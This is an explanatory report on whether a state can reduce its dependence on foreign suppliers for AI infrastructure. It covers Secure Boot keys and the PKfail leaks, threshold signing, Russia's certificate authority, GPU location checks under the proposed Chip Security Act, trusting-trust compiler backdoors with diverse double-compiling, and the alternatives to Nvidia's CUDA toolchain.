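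Replacing Microsoft's certificates with the state's own also improves security. A server with Microsoft's certificates in its allowed list will run any boot program Microsoft has signed unless the forbidden list blocks it. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes one such program, which had a flaw that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot on any machine that trusted the key used for shim. A server that accepted only the state's own boot programs would have refused it. The NSA has encouraged administrators to customise Secure Boot instead of disabling it when it causes problems, and NCSC New Zealand passed this advice on to the country's organisations in *NSA Technical Report*.

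The state must then do the work that Microsoft and the manufacturers used to do. It must sign every new boot program before its servers can use it, and follow newly discovered flaws closely enough to keep its forbidden list current. Even the UEFI Forum, the body behind the standard, has fallen behind on this. Matrosov and Pagani found that the forbidden list it publishes had lacked some of the entries in Microsoft's list for more than six months.

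Installing keys may mean visiting each machine in person, according to the NSA. A state could give every server a different Platform Key so that one stolen key would endanger only one server, but it would then have to sign each change to the Key Exchange Keys separately for every server.

Many add-in cards, such as network cards, storage controllers and GPUs, carry start-up code called an option ROM, which the firmware runs before Linux. Secure Boot checks this code too, and card makers have relied on Microsoft's 2011 key to sign it. If the state removes the 2011 certificate, the firmware won't run the code, and Red Hat warns that the hardware will not function properly. A server that loads its operating system through such a card might not start at all. According to Red Hat, option ROMs are why hardware makers have no plans to remove the certificate soon.

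The state could keep the 2011 certificate, but its servers would then also trust every boot program Microsoft signed with the same key. It could instead add a hash of each card's code to the allowed list and replace the hash whenever the card maker issued an update. Trusting the cards alone will become easier as more of them carry code signed with the 2023 option ROM key, because a server can trust that key without trusting outside boot programs.

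Even with a new PK, the manufacturer also keeps control of the firmware that performs these checks. On many Intel machines, a feature called Boot Guard checks that firmware against a hash fused into the hardware.

### Keys that leaked and a key that nobody had

Anyone who takes over the PK must also guard it, and some of the world's largest computer makers have done that badly. AMI, an American firmware company, supplies boot software to many manufacturers. It included a test PK for development and expected each manufacturer to replace it. Many did not, and sold machines with the test PK, whose certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST".

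The security company Binarly discovered this in 2024. A suspected employee of a firmware developer had published the private half of one test key on GitHub, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly then searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. Its report, *PKfail* (2024), gives these results:

- More than 10% of the images used an untrusted test key. For images from the last four years, the figure was 8%.
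- Almost 900 device models were affected.
- There were 22 different test keys.
- The first affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

An attacker who had the private key and access to one of these machines could approve a new KEK, rewrite the lists and run a malicious program before the operating system started. The owner would still see that Secure Boot was on. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) says that nothing in the system automatically prevented a manufacturer from shipping a test key. It lists Fujitsu data-centre servers among the affected products, along with Supermicro machines that were fixed by later firmware.

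The 10% comes from Binarly's own collection of firmware, so the share of affected machines in use may differ. The rate was similar among images that members of the public uploaded to Binarly's free checking service, where 791 of 10,095, about 8%, contained an untrusted key, according to the LABScon slides for *PKfail* (2024). By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year.

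In 2023 a ransomware gang published data stolen from the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI, including Boot Guard keys for 116 devices. A manufacturer can replace a leaked PK with an update, but Boot Guard keys are harder to replace because their hash is fused into the hardware.

Canonical had the opposite problem. When it set up the virtual machines it supplies, it deliberately destroyed the private half of their PK so that nobody could steal it. As a result, nobody could use it to approve Microsoft's new KEK in 2026. Because Canonical also supplied the virtual machines' firmware, it was able to add code there that installed the new certificates directly. A state that lost the PK for its physical servers would probably have to send someone to reset them one by one.

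### Sharing approval among several holders

A signing key with a single holder can be lost or stolen, or one government can seize it. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, reduces this risk by requiring several people to sign. The software that installs updates starts with a list of *n* trusted root keys and a threshold, *k*. It accepts a change to the root file, which lists the keys for all other roles, only if at least *k* of the *n* key holders have signed it.

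If signing requires *k* of *n* key holders, an attacker must control *k* of them to forge a change. Blocking a change takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, which leaves only *k* − 1 holders to sign. The two thresholds add up to *n* + 1, so requiring one more holder to forge a change means one fewer can block it.

Suppose the five holders live in Brazil, France, India, Japan and the United States, and each government can compel only the holder on its own territory.

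| Rule | Governments needed to forge | Governments needed to block | Lost keys the system can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Under 3-of-5, two governments cannot approve or block a change against the wishes of the other three. Under 2-of-5, two can push out a malicious change, but three cannot block a legitimate one that the other two approve. A country would prefer 2-of-5 if it mainly fears being cut off, and 3-of-5 if it mainly fears sabotage.

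Where the key holders live matters as much as the threshold. If two of the five lived in the United States, the US government could forge a change alone under 2-of-5, but would need one more holder under 3-of-5. Close allies may also act together, so a cautious designer would count them as one country.

*Signing Keys*, the guide for RSTUF, a program for running TUF, gives an example in which two of five keys must sign. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, requires three of five by default, with each key on a separate hardware device. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) says the organisers chose key holders from different companies and regions.

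Forgery generally does more damage than blocking. If holders refuse to sign, existing files remain valid until they expire, leaving some time to negotiate or set up a replacement. If attackers obtain enough root keys to forge a change, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines, and says safe recovery is nearly impossible. This favors requiring three of five holders to sign, unless being cut off is much more likely than forgery.

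A signing threshold helps only if the key holders know what they are signing. In the SolarWinds attack, the company unknowingly signed malicious code with its genuine key, and five honest holders could make the same mistake.

Secure Boot has no such threshold. One valid KEK signature is enough to change the lists, so a machine with KEKs from Microsoft and its manufacturer effectively uses a 1-of-2 rule, under which either company can make a change without the other's approval.

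*TALUS* (2026) describes a way for several holders to jointly produce one ordinary signature in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. This adds a threshold without changing the machines that check signatures, provided they already support ML-DSA. The intended uses include signing firmware with a key shared between organisations in different regions. Each key can safely make only about 8,000 to 16,000 signatures. The scheme is also new, and another researcher found two ways to recover the secret key from an earlier version.

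Another approach makes it hard to sign an update secretly. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that users' machines accept a signed statement only if many independent witnesses have also signed it. A government could still force a supplier to approve a special update for one foreign ministry, but the witnesses would see that the update existed.

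### When foreign authorities withdrew Russia's web certificates

Web browsers are stricter than Secure Boot about old certificates. A browser shows a warning or refuses to connect if a site's certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it. AI services offered over the internet normally depend on the same kind of certificate.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some foreign certificate issuers stopped serving Russian customers. Smyshlyaev's *Соединение защищено* ("The connection is secure"), a slide presentation from the Russian cryptography company CryptoPro, lists revoked certificates at the central bank, the defence ministry, and the banks VTB, Sberbank and Promsvyazbank. It also names Sectigo and DigiCert among the companies that stopped issuing certificates to Russian sites. DigiCert's *Latest News In PKI* (2022) confirms that the company had not renewed certificates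 for .ru addresses.

The withdrawal hit some of Russia's most important institutions but probably had little effect on most Russian sites. Smyshlyaev counts 960,000 certificates in .ru from Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit that is not on his list of issuers that withdrew, compared with 85,000 from DigiCert and 55,000 from Sectigo.

In March 2022 Russia's digital ministry began offering free certificates from its own certificate authority, issued within five working days of a request. Setting up an authority is easy, but its certificates are of little use until browsers trust them. Computing's *Russia to issue its own security certificates to beat sanctions* reported that two Russian browsers, Yandex and Atom, already trusted them, and that officials were advising people to switch to those browsers.

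Four years later, a notice on a St Petersburg government website, *Безопасный доступ к сайтам и онлайн-сервисам* (2026) ("Secure access to sites and online services"), still recommended Yandex Browser and told users of other browsers to install the ministry's certificates themselves. Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reported that seven large banks, including Sber and VTB, used certificates from the Chinese company TrustAsia until the end of July 2026, then switched to the Russian state's within days. T-Bank switched only an older web address and left its main one unchanged.

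Russia's authority has therefore become important at home, but most foreign browsers don't automatically trust it. It also gives the Russian state a new power over its citizens. Whoever controls an authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website. With access to the network, they could then impersonate the site and read what people send. Yandex's *How to check for SSL/TLS site certificates* says a public log records the names of sites that receive the state's certificates, which may help outsiders spot a suspicious one.

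A ministry has a much easier task when its only users are its own staff, because it can install its authority's certificate on every computer it manages. A service for the general public needs the cooperation of browser makers, most of which are American.

### Boot and update keys under the four tests

If Microsoft refused to sign anything more for a country's Linux developers, servers that already work would keep starting with their existing shims, as they did after June 2026. The developers would run into trouble when the next serious flaw in shim was found, or when new hardware did not trust the old signatures. Web certificates would fail much sooner, because they have short lifetimes and browsers reject expired ones.

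Inspection is easier here than for most firmware. Standard Linux commands list every certificate in the four stores, and shim's source code is public. The NSA recommends checking new machines on delivery, which would have exposed many of the PKfail keys because their names contained warnings. But these checks can't show how carefully Microsoft or a manufacturer guards the private keys.

The state has most to gain from modification. With its own platform key (PK), it can approve an operating system that no foreign company has signed. To do this, it needs staff to run the system, a secure place to keep the key, and a plan for the add-in cards.

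Any foreign company with a KEK on the server could sign an entry that blocks the server's boot program, and that company's government might order it to. The entry would still have to reach the machine. On a Linux server that the state runs itself, administrators can test such updates first or refuse them. If they have removed the foreign KEKs, the firmware will reject updates signed with those keys.

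## Could an exporting government track or disable AI chips abroad?

A government with power over a chip maker might use that power to verify where a chip is, limit what it does, or switch it off. Public debate often mixes up the three, although only location verification is in regular use.

| Power | What it would mean in practice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying location | A chip proves that it is within a certain distance of a trusted computer | Exists, and a US bill could require it for exported AI chips |
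| Limiting use | A chip slows down or refuses to work outside an approved country or without a licence | Proposed |
| Switching off | The maker or its government sends a command and the chip stops | Alleged, without public evidence |

Chip makers have limited their products for commercial reasons. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming GPU, the RTX 3060, designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The chip, its firmware and its driver enforced the limit together, but within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it.

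Since a GPU runs only firmware signed by its maker, Nvidia could presumably add a limit or an off switch in a later update. Owners could refuse that update, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a chip they already own contains a hidden function.

### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Satellite positioning works badly for GPUs, because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to time the chip's reply to a message:

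1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.

If the round trip took time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *v* × *t* / 2. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. Radio signals travel through air at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which would raise the limit to about 1,500 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure.

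An operator can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but not closer, because no signal travels faster than light and the chip cannot sign a number before receiving it. A decoy computer next to the server cannot answer for the chip unless someone has copied the chip's key.

If a GPU is supposed to be in Malaysia, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out a data centre in mainland China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China. The time the chip takes to sign a reply and any detours in the cables also add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 100 to 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the server.

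Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the location check's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. A slow or missing reply may only mean that the network is congested or the chip is switched off. The check also cannot identify who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company renting a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

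Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers, which suggests the servers could cost less.

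Nvidia already has a tool for tracking chips, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and signal delay. Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect or what happens to companies that refuse. Nvidia supports the tool's signed reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the many Hopper chips already abroad.

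### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn such checks into a condition of export. Its fullest recent wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June 2026. It covers AI chips for data centres when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

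- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, provided a US company or its subsidiary keeps secure control of the chips;
- location checks by signal delay, using a landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- other methods, or combinations of methods, that Commerce finds convincing.

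A dependent state could comply with the first option by admitting inspectors, without letting its chips respond to signals from abroad. The second would favour data centres run by American companies, which is a problem for a state trying to depend less on those companies.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
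| 270 days | Must publish draft rules |
| One year | Must issue final rules and start requiring the mechanisms |
| Two years | Must assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, then repeat this annually for three years |
| Up to two years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The Act is meant to stop diversion to "destinations of concern", which are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. Commerce could therefore later add a country that buys chips as a friend of the US today.

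Nothing in the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Act also cannot be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. On this wording, the Act would not order a kill switch, but it would not forbid Nvidia from building one or settle whether another law could require it.

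The first version of the Chip Security Act came closer to the second power, limiting use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision dated 15 July 2025, shows that Commerce was originally to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 wording does not include this.

### The bill's route to the 2027 defence bill

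Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025, and Huizenga introduced it in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others from both parties. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to start requiring location checks. The July 2025 revision extended this to a year and added the clause on kill switches. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, also called for exploring location checks.

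The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes two reasonable criticisms of the committee's version. "Periodic" inspections may give an operator time to prepare, whereas random visits would not, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The June amendment loosened the wording further. The committee's version required Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the amendment provides only that the rules "may" include this.

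The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July. By then lawmakers were moving to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence package, and Beijing had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

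House Republicans released the defence bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The package includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) ("Proposed US defence act contains three laws on chip exports to China"). The Act was not law as of 9 December, and its final wording may differ from the June amendment.

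### Smuggling, feasibility and new weaknesses

Supporters of the Act point to the scale of smuggling. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer. Typically a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites an American prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An inspector counting boxes might not notice that servers were dummies, but a dummy could not sign a random number from a landmark server. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers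 with Nvidia chips into China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, questions whether the checks are practical. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before any mandate. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account in November 2026. He said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's memory of the conversation. But Nvidia's decision later that month to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports his claim that basic chip tracking is feasible.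 It is much weaker evidence on whether the checks would defeat a smuggler who had months to work on a stolen chip.

Nvidia's main security objection is that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials recover users' keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the recovery system. His attack did not let outsiders read messages, so it mainly shows that built-in controls can fail. Reber's broader worry is still sound, because anyone who stole the means of sending a shutdown command could disable many customers' chips at once.

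The argument is weaker for location checks, because a chip that signs a random number does not have to accept commands or reveal its data. But any new firmware could contain mistakes, and the June amendment requires Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

Tracking could also reduce American sales and influence, because some foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers. For now, this is less likely because Chinese chips perform worse and are in limited supply.

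Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This would allow a government to limit the chip's use, and for a dependent state it might come close to an off switch, because the government could decline to renew the licence instead of sending a shutdown command.

### China's inquiry into the H20

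On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to provide documents and explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export limits. Nvidia had announced about two weeks earlier that Washington would let it resume H20 sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

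Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In an article the following week, Reber also denied that the chips contained kill switches or spyware.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and no outside researcher is publicly known to have found a remote shutdown function in an H20. The American proposals it cited were real, but they concerned tracking future exports and are not evidence about a chip already on sale. Nvidia's denial is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot read the GPU's firmware. The accusation is best treated as unproven, and Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if anyone proved it.

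In August 2025, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause production. In September, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. China was also trying to build up its own chip industry, so these steps do not show that officials had found anything in the H20. By December 2026, Washington was allowing the more powerful H200 into China case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling it there, according to Faisal.

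### What a buyer could check or block

A buyer can inspect some of this system. Nvidia has said that Fleet Intelligence is available as an open-source project (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A state's engineers could therefore examine the published code and compare it with the data leaving their servers. They could also run sample machines on an isolated network for months and watch for unexpected messages or failures.

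Such tests can detect an active function, but they cannot prove that none exists. A hidden switch might respond only to a date or message that never comes up in the laboratory. A clean result from one batch of chips is also weak evidence about the next batch, or about the same chips after a firmware update.

Blocking signals is easier than finding hidden functions in a chip. A data-centre GPU communicates through its server, so a state that controls the server's network connections, including those of its management controller, can block most signals from outside. This is feasible for a ministry's internal system but much harder for a public cloud, whose customers need the internet.

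Disconnecting a chip would protect it from a remote shutdown command. But if Congress adopted operating licences that chips had to renew regularly, a disconnected chip could stop working once its licence expired.

An isolated chip also cannot answer a location check. Under the June amendment, failing the check would not disable the chip, but the seller might have to report the failure to Commerce, and the buyer's next order could be harder to license. A state that wants both isolation and new chips would do better to negotiate on-site inspections before it buys. The amendment leaves room for this because it lets Commerce set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and calls for flexibility where the checks conflict with national data laws.

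## Can a state check or replace the compilers and build systems it relies on?

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and usually rearranges the operations to make the program faster. Machine code is slow and difficult for people to read, so a ministry checking Linux for back doors will read the source code and assume that the compiler translated it faithfully.

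### Thompson's argument

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why that assumption can fail. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so each new version must be compiled by an older one, which can pass on information that no longer appears in the source.

His harmless example was a symbol for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler understands the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The source no longer contains the number 11, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

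A back door can pass down the same way. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the system's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice, so the attacker adds a second alteration that inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source once, the attacker restores the original. The source of both programs is then clean, but every new compiler still carries the back door and puts it into every new login program.

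Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. He added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could hide the same trick, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on Ken Thompson's lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the back door while investigating. In 2009 a virus called Induc spread in a related way. It altered a library file of the Delphi compiler so that programs built with the compiler carried the virus.

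### Diverse double-compiling

For 25 years there was no practical way to rule out such an attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed one from an idea that the programmer Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect compiler's machine code *A*, its published source *s*, and a second, independent compiler *T*. In the common case where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the test runs as follows:

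1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the tester has the wrong source or settings and must fix that first.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*A* and *B* will contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they must give the same output when they compile the same file. When they compile *s*, *A* reproduces itself and *B* produces *C*, so *C* should equal *A*. If *A* contains a back door that is absent from *s*, neither *B* nor *C* will have it.

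Wheeler proved this formally from a set of assumptions, including these:

- *T* handles every language feature in *s* in the way *s* requires.
- Nothing hidden in *T*, the test machines or the comparison tool affects these particular compilations.
- The compiler that *s* describes gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

If a different compiler originally built *A*, the tester uses that compiler's source in step 2.

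A match proves that *A* corresponds to *s*, but somebody still has to read *s* to check that it is harmless, which is far easier than reading machine code. A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption failed. When Wheeler tested a small C compiler called tcc, the process exposed an ordinary defect in how tcc handled some 8-bit values. The process also caught a Lisp compiler that had a deliberate back door, and it worked on GCC, one of the world's most widely used compilers.

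One objection is that *A* and *T* might share a fault. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in the 1980s that programs written independently to the same specification fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Wheeler replies that his test looks for a self-copying back door, which takes clever programming and is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident.

This makes the method well suited to governments. *T* can be slow, limited and useless for everyday work, as long as it can compile *s*. A state could write its own *T* and keep it secret, or repeat the test with several compilers from different countries. To avoid detection in the repeated tests, an attacker would have to have corrupted all of those compilers.

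### From CUDA source to GPU machine code

A model's heaviest calculations run on GPUs. Programmers often write them in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of the language C++, as short programs called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel). NVIDIA (2026) describes how its tool nvcc turns a CUDA file into something a GPU can run:

1. nvcc separates the code for the main processor from the code for the GPU. It sends the first part to an ordinary compiler, such as GCC.
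2. Nvidia's own compiler turns the GPU part into PTX, a readable text format for an idealised GPU.
3. An assembler called ptxas converts the PTX into machine code for a particular generation, such as Hopper.
4. nvcc packs the machine code, the PTX or both into the finished program. When the program starts, the driver looks for machine code that suits the GPU. If there is none, the driver converts the PTX itself.

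Nvidia does not promise that machine code for one generation of GPUs will run on the next, so developers often include PTX for future GPUs. If a program includes only PTX, a driver update can change the machine code that the GPU runs without anyone rebuilding the program. A newer route uses a format called cuda_tile instead of PTX, but it also relies on Nvidia's tools.

Nvidia describes its GPU compilers and assembler as proprietary, and it has not published the source of the assembler, ptxas. Without that source (*s*), a state cannot carry out step 2 of diverse double-compiling. Nvidia, or an auditor with access to the source, could run the test. Writing a rival assembler would not solve the problem, because two untampered assemblers can arrange the same calculation differently, and a difference between their outputs would not prove tampering.

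Outsiders have learned a lot about Nvidia's ptxas by reverse-engineering it. *PTXAS v13.0*, an independent analysis, describes a 37.7-megabyte program with about 40,000 functions and 159 optimisation phases. Much could be hidden in a program that large, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia has hidden anything in it.

Checking the machine code ptxas produces is more promising than checking ptxas itself. A ministry runs a limited set of kernels, so its engineers could examine the machine code for the most sensitive ones. *CuLifter* (2026) describes how to turn GPU machine code back into a more readable form, but ptxas discards much of the structure and type information in PTX when it converts it. *EoSS* provides tested lists of machine instructions for seven Nvidia architectures, with 443 to 1,239 instruction classes in each.

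Nvidia supplies a disassembler, which displays machine code as text, but no public tool for turning that text back into machine code for recent data-centre GPUs. In *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, Gai (2026) built one by working out the encoding rules from existing files. The tool exactly rebuilt the executable code in all 3,225 test files, about 3.4 billion bytes in total. Engineers can use it to change individual machine instructions, but it does not compile PTX into machine code, so it cannot replace ptxas.

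Gai also found that Nvidia's disassembler sometimes displays different machine instructions as the same text, so an inspector who relied on it alone could miss a difference. A state can keep inspected code in use by telling nvcc to include only machine code for the GPUs it owns, which leaves the driver no PTX to convert.

### Closed libraries and the CUDA licence

Most AI programs also call libraries that Nvidia has already compiled. Two of these, cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for common neural-network operations, are closed. Nvidia does publish the source of NCCL, which moves data between GPUs, but building its GPU code still requires Nvidia's compilers. Other developers' libraries can have the same dependence. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) reports that FlashInfer, a library for running language models, is only partly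 open and needs many proprietary files.

The licence adds legal limits to the technical ones. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), which covers the CUDA tools and the driver, includes these terms:

- Users may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the software.
- They may develop applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs.
- They may not take apart the tools' output in order to translate it for another company's chips.
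- Nvidia may end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a country. Users must then stop using it and destroy their copies, though applications they have already distributed are unaffected.
- US export law applies, and courts in Santa Clara County, California, hear disputes.

Nvidia's ban on translation layers appears in the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*. The article suggests that Nvidia was targeting ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other chips, and some Chinese chip makers. The clause concerns the output of Nvidia's tools, so it does not appear to stop a state from recompiling its own source code with a different compiler.

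Courts may not enforce every term everywhere. EU law, for example, gives lawful users a limited right to decompile software to make other programs work with it, and a contract cannot remove that right. nvcc runs on the developer's own machine, so the clause on leaving a country would not stop it from working. A government might ignore the clause in an emergency, but doing so would be much riskier for a bank or cloud company with business in the United States.

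### What could replace CUDA

The main alternatives replace different parts of the path from source to machine code.

| Software | What it does | What the state still cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts | Compiles for many processors, including GPUs | ptxas, when the target is an Nvidia GPU |
| Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI | Lets programmers write one kernel for several makes of chip | ptxas, when the target is an Nvidia GPU |
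| ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source software | Does CUDA's job on AMD GPUs | The GPU's signed firmware |
| CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips | Does CUDA's job on Ascend chips | The inside of Huawei's compiler, and the chip's firmware |

*Xe-Forge* (2026) explains that Triton's compiler produces PTX for Nvidia GPUs and AMD's assembly language for AMD GPUs. A state that rewrites its kernels in Triton but keeps its Nvidia GPUs therefore still depends on ptxas, though the rewrite would make it easier to change chips later.

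Ringlein and colleagues at IBM Research tested whether such portable code can be fast enough. They wrote a Triton kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Attention often takes the most time of any part of the model. Their first version ran at 19.7% of the speed of the best existing code, and extensive tuning raised that to 105.9%. The kernel runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and vLLM has adopted it as the default for AMD. For comparison, FlashAttention, a leading attention library, has more than 70,000 lines of code, mostly CUDA.

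This is strong evidence for one very important kernel, but the gap between the two figures shows how much expert work the result took. Meta had a similar experience with its own AI chip. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that 11 of 16 GPU kernels worked on it directly and fast enough for their purpose. Some of the code had relied on GPU behaviour that Triton does not guarantee, and the chip rounded some numbers differently. The engineers accepted slightly lower peak speed in return for much faster development.

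For AMD, developers can also convert existing CUDA code into HIP, a similar language. *CASS* (2026) trained AI models to do this and measured 88.2% accuracy, so roughly one translation in eight still needed correction. The translated code ran as fast as native code in 85% of cases. The British company Spectral Compute offers SCALE, a modified version of LLVM that compiles CUDA source for other chips. *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026) says SCALE's developers either rewrite closed libraries such as cuBLAS or substitute AMD's equivalents.

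AMD's ROCm also makes inspection easier. Its GPU compiler is based on LLVM, so a state could check it with diverse double-compiling. But AMD is an American company, and a US export order could cover both AMD and Nvidia.

Huawei's CANN avoids American suppliers but currently takes more work to use. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes it as a counterpart to Nvidia's toolkit, with its own compiler, runtime software and communication library. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, moved two demanding AI services to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, which required twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM. One fault silently corrupted a model's output, and under heavy load the chips sometimes reported errors that forced a restart. Yu also had to turn off several speed optimizations.

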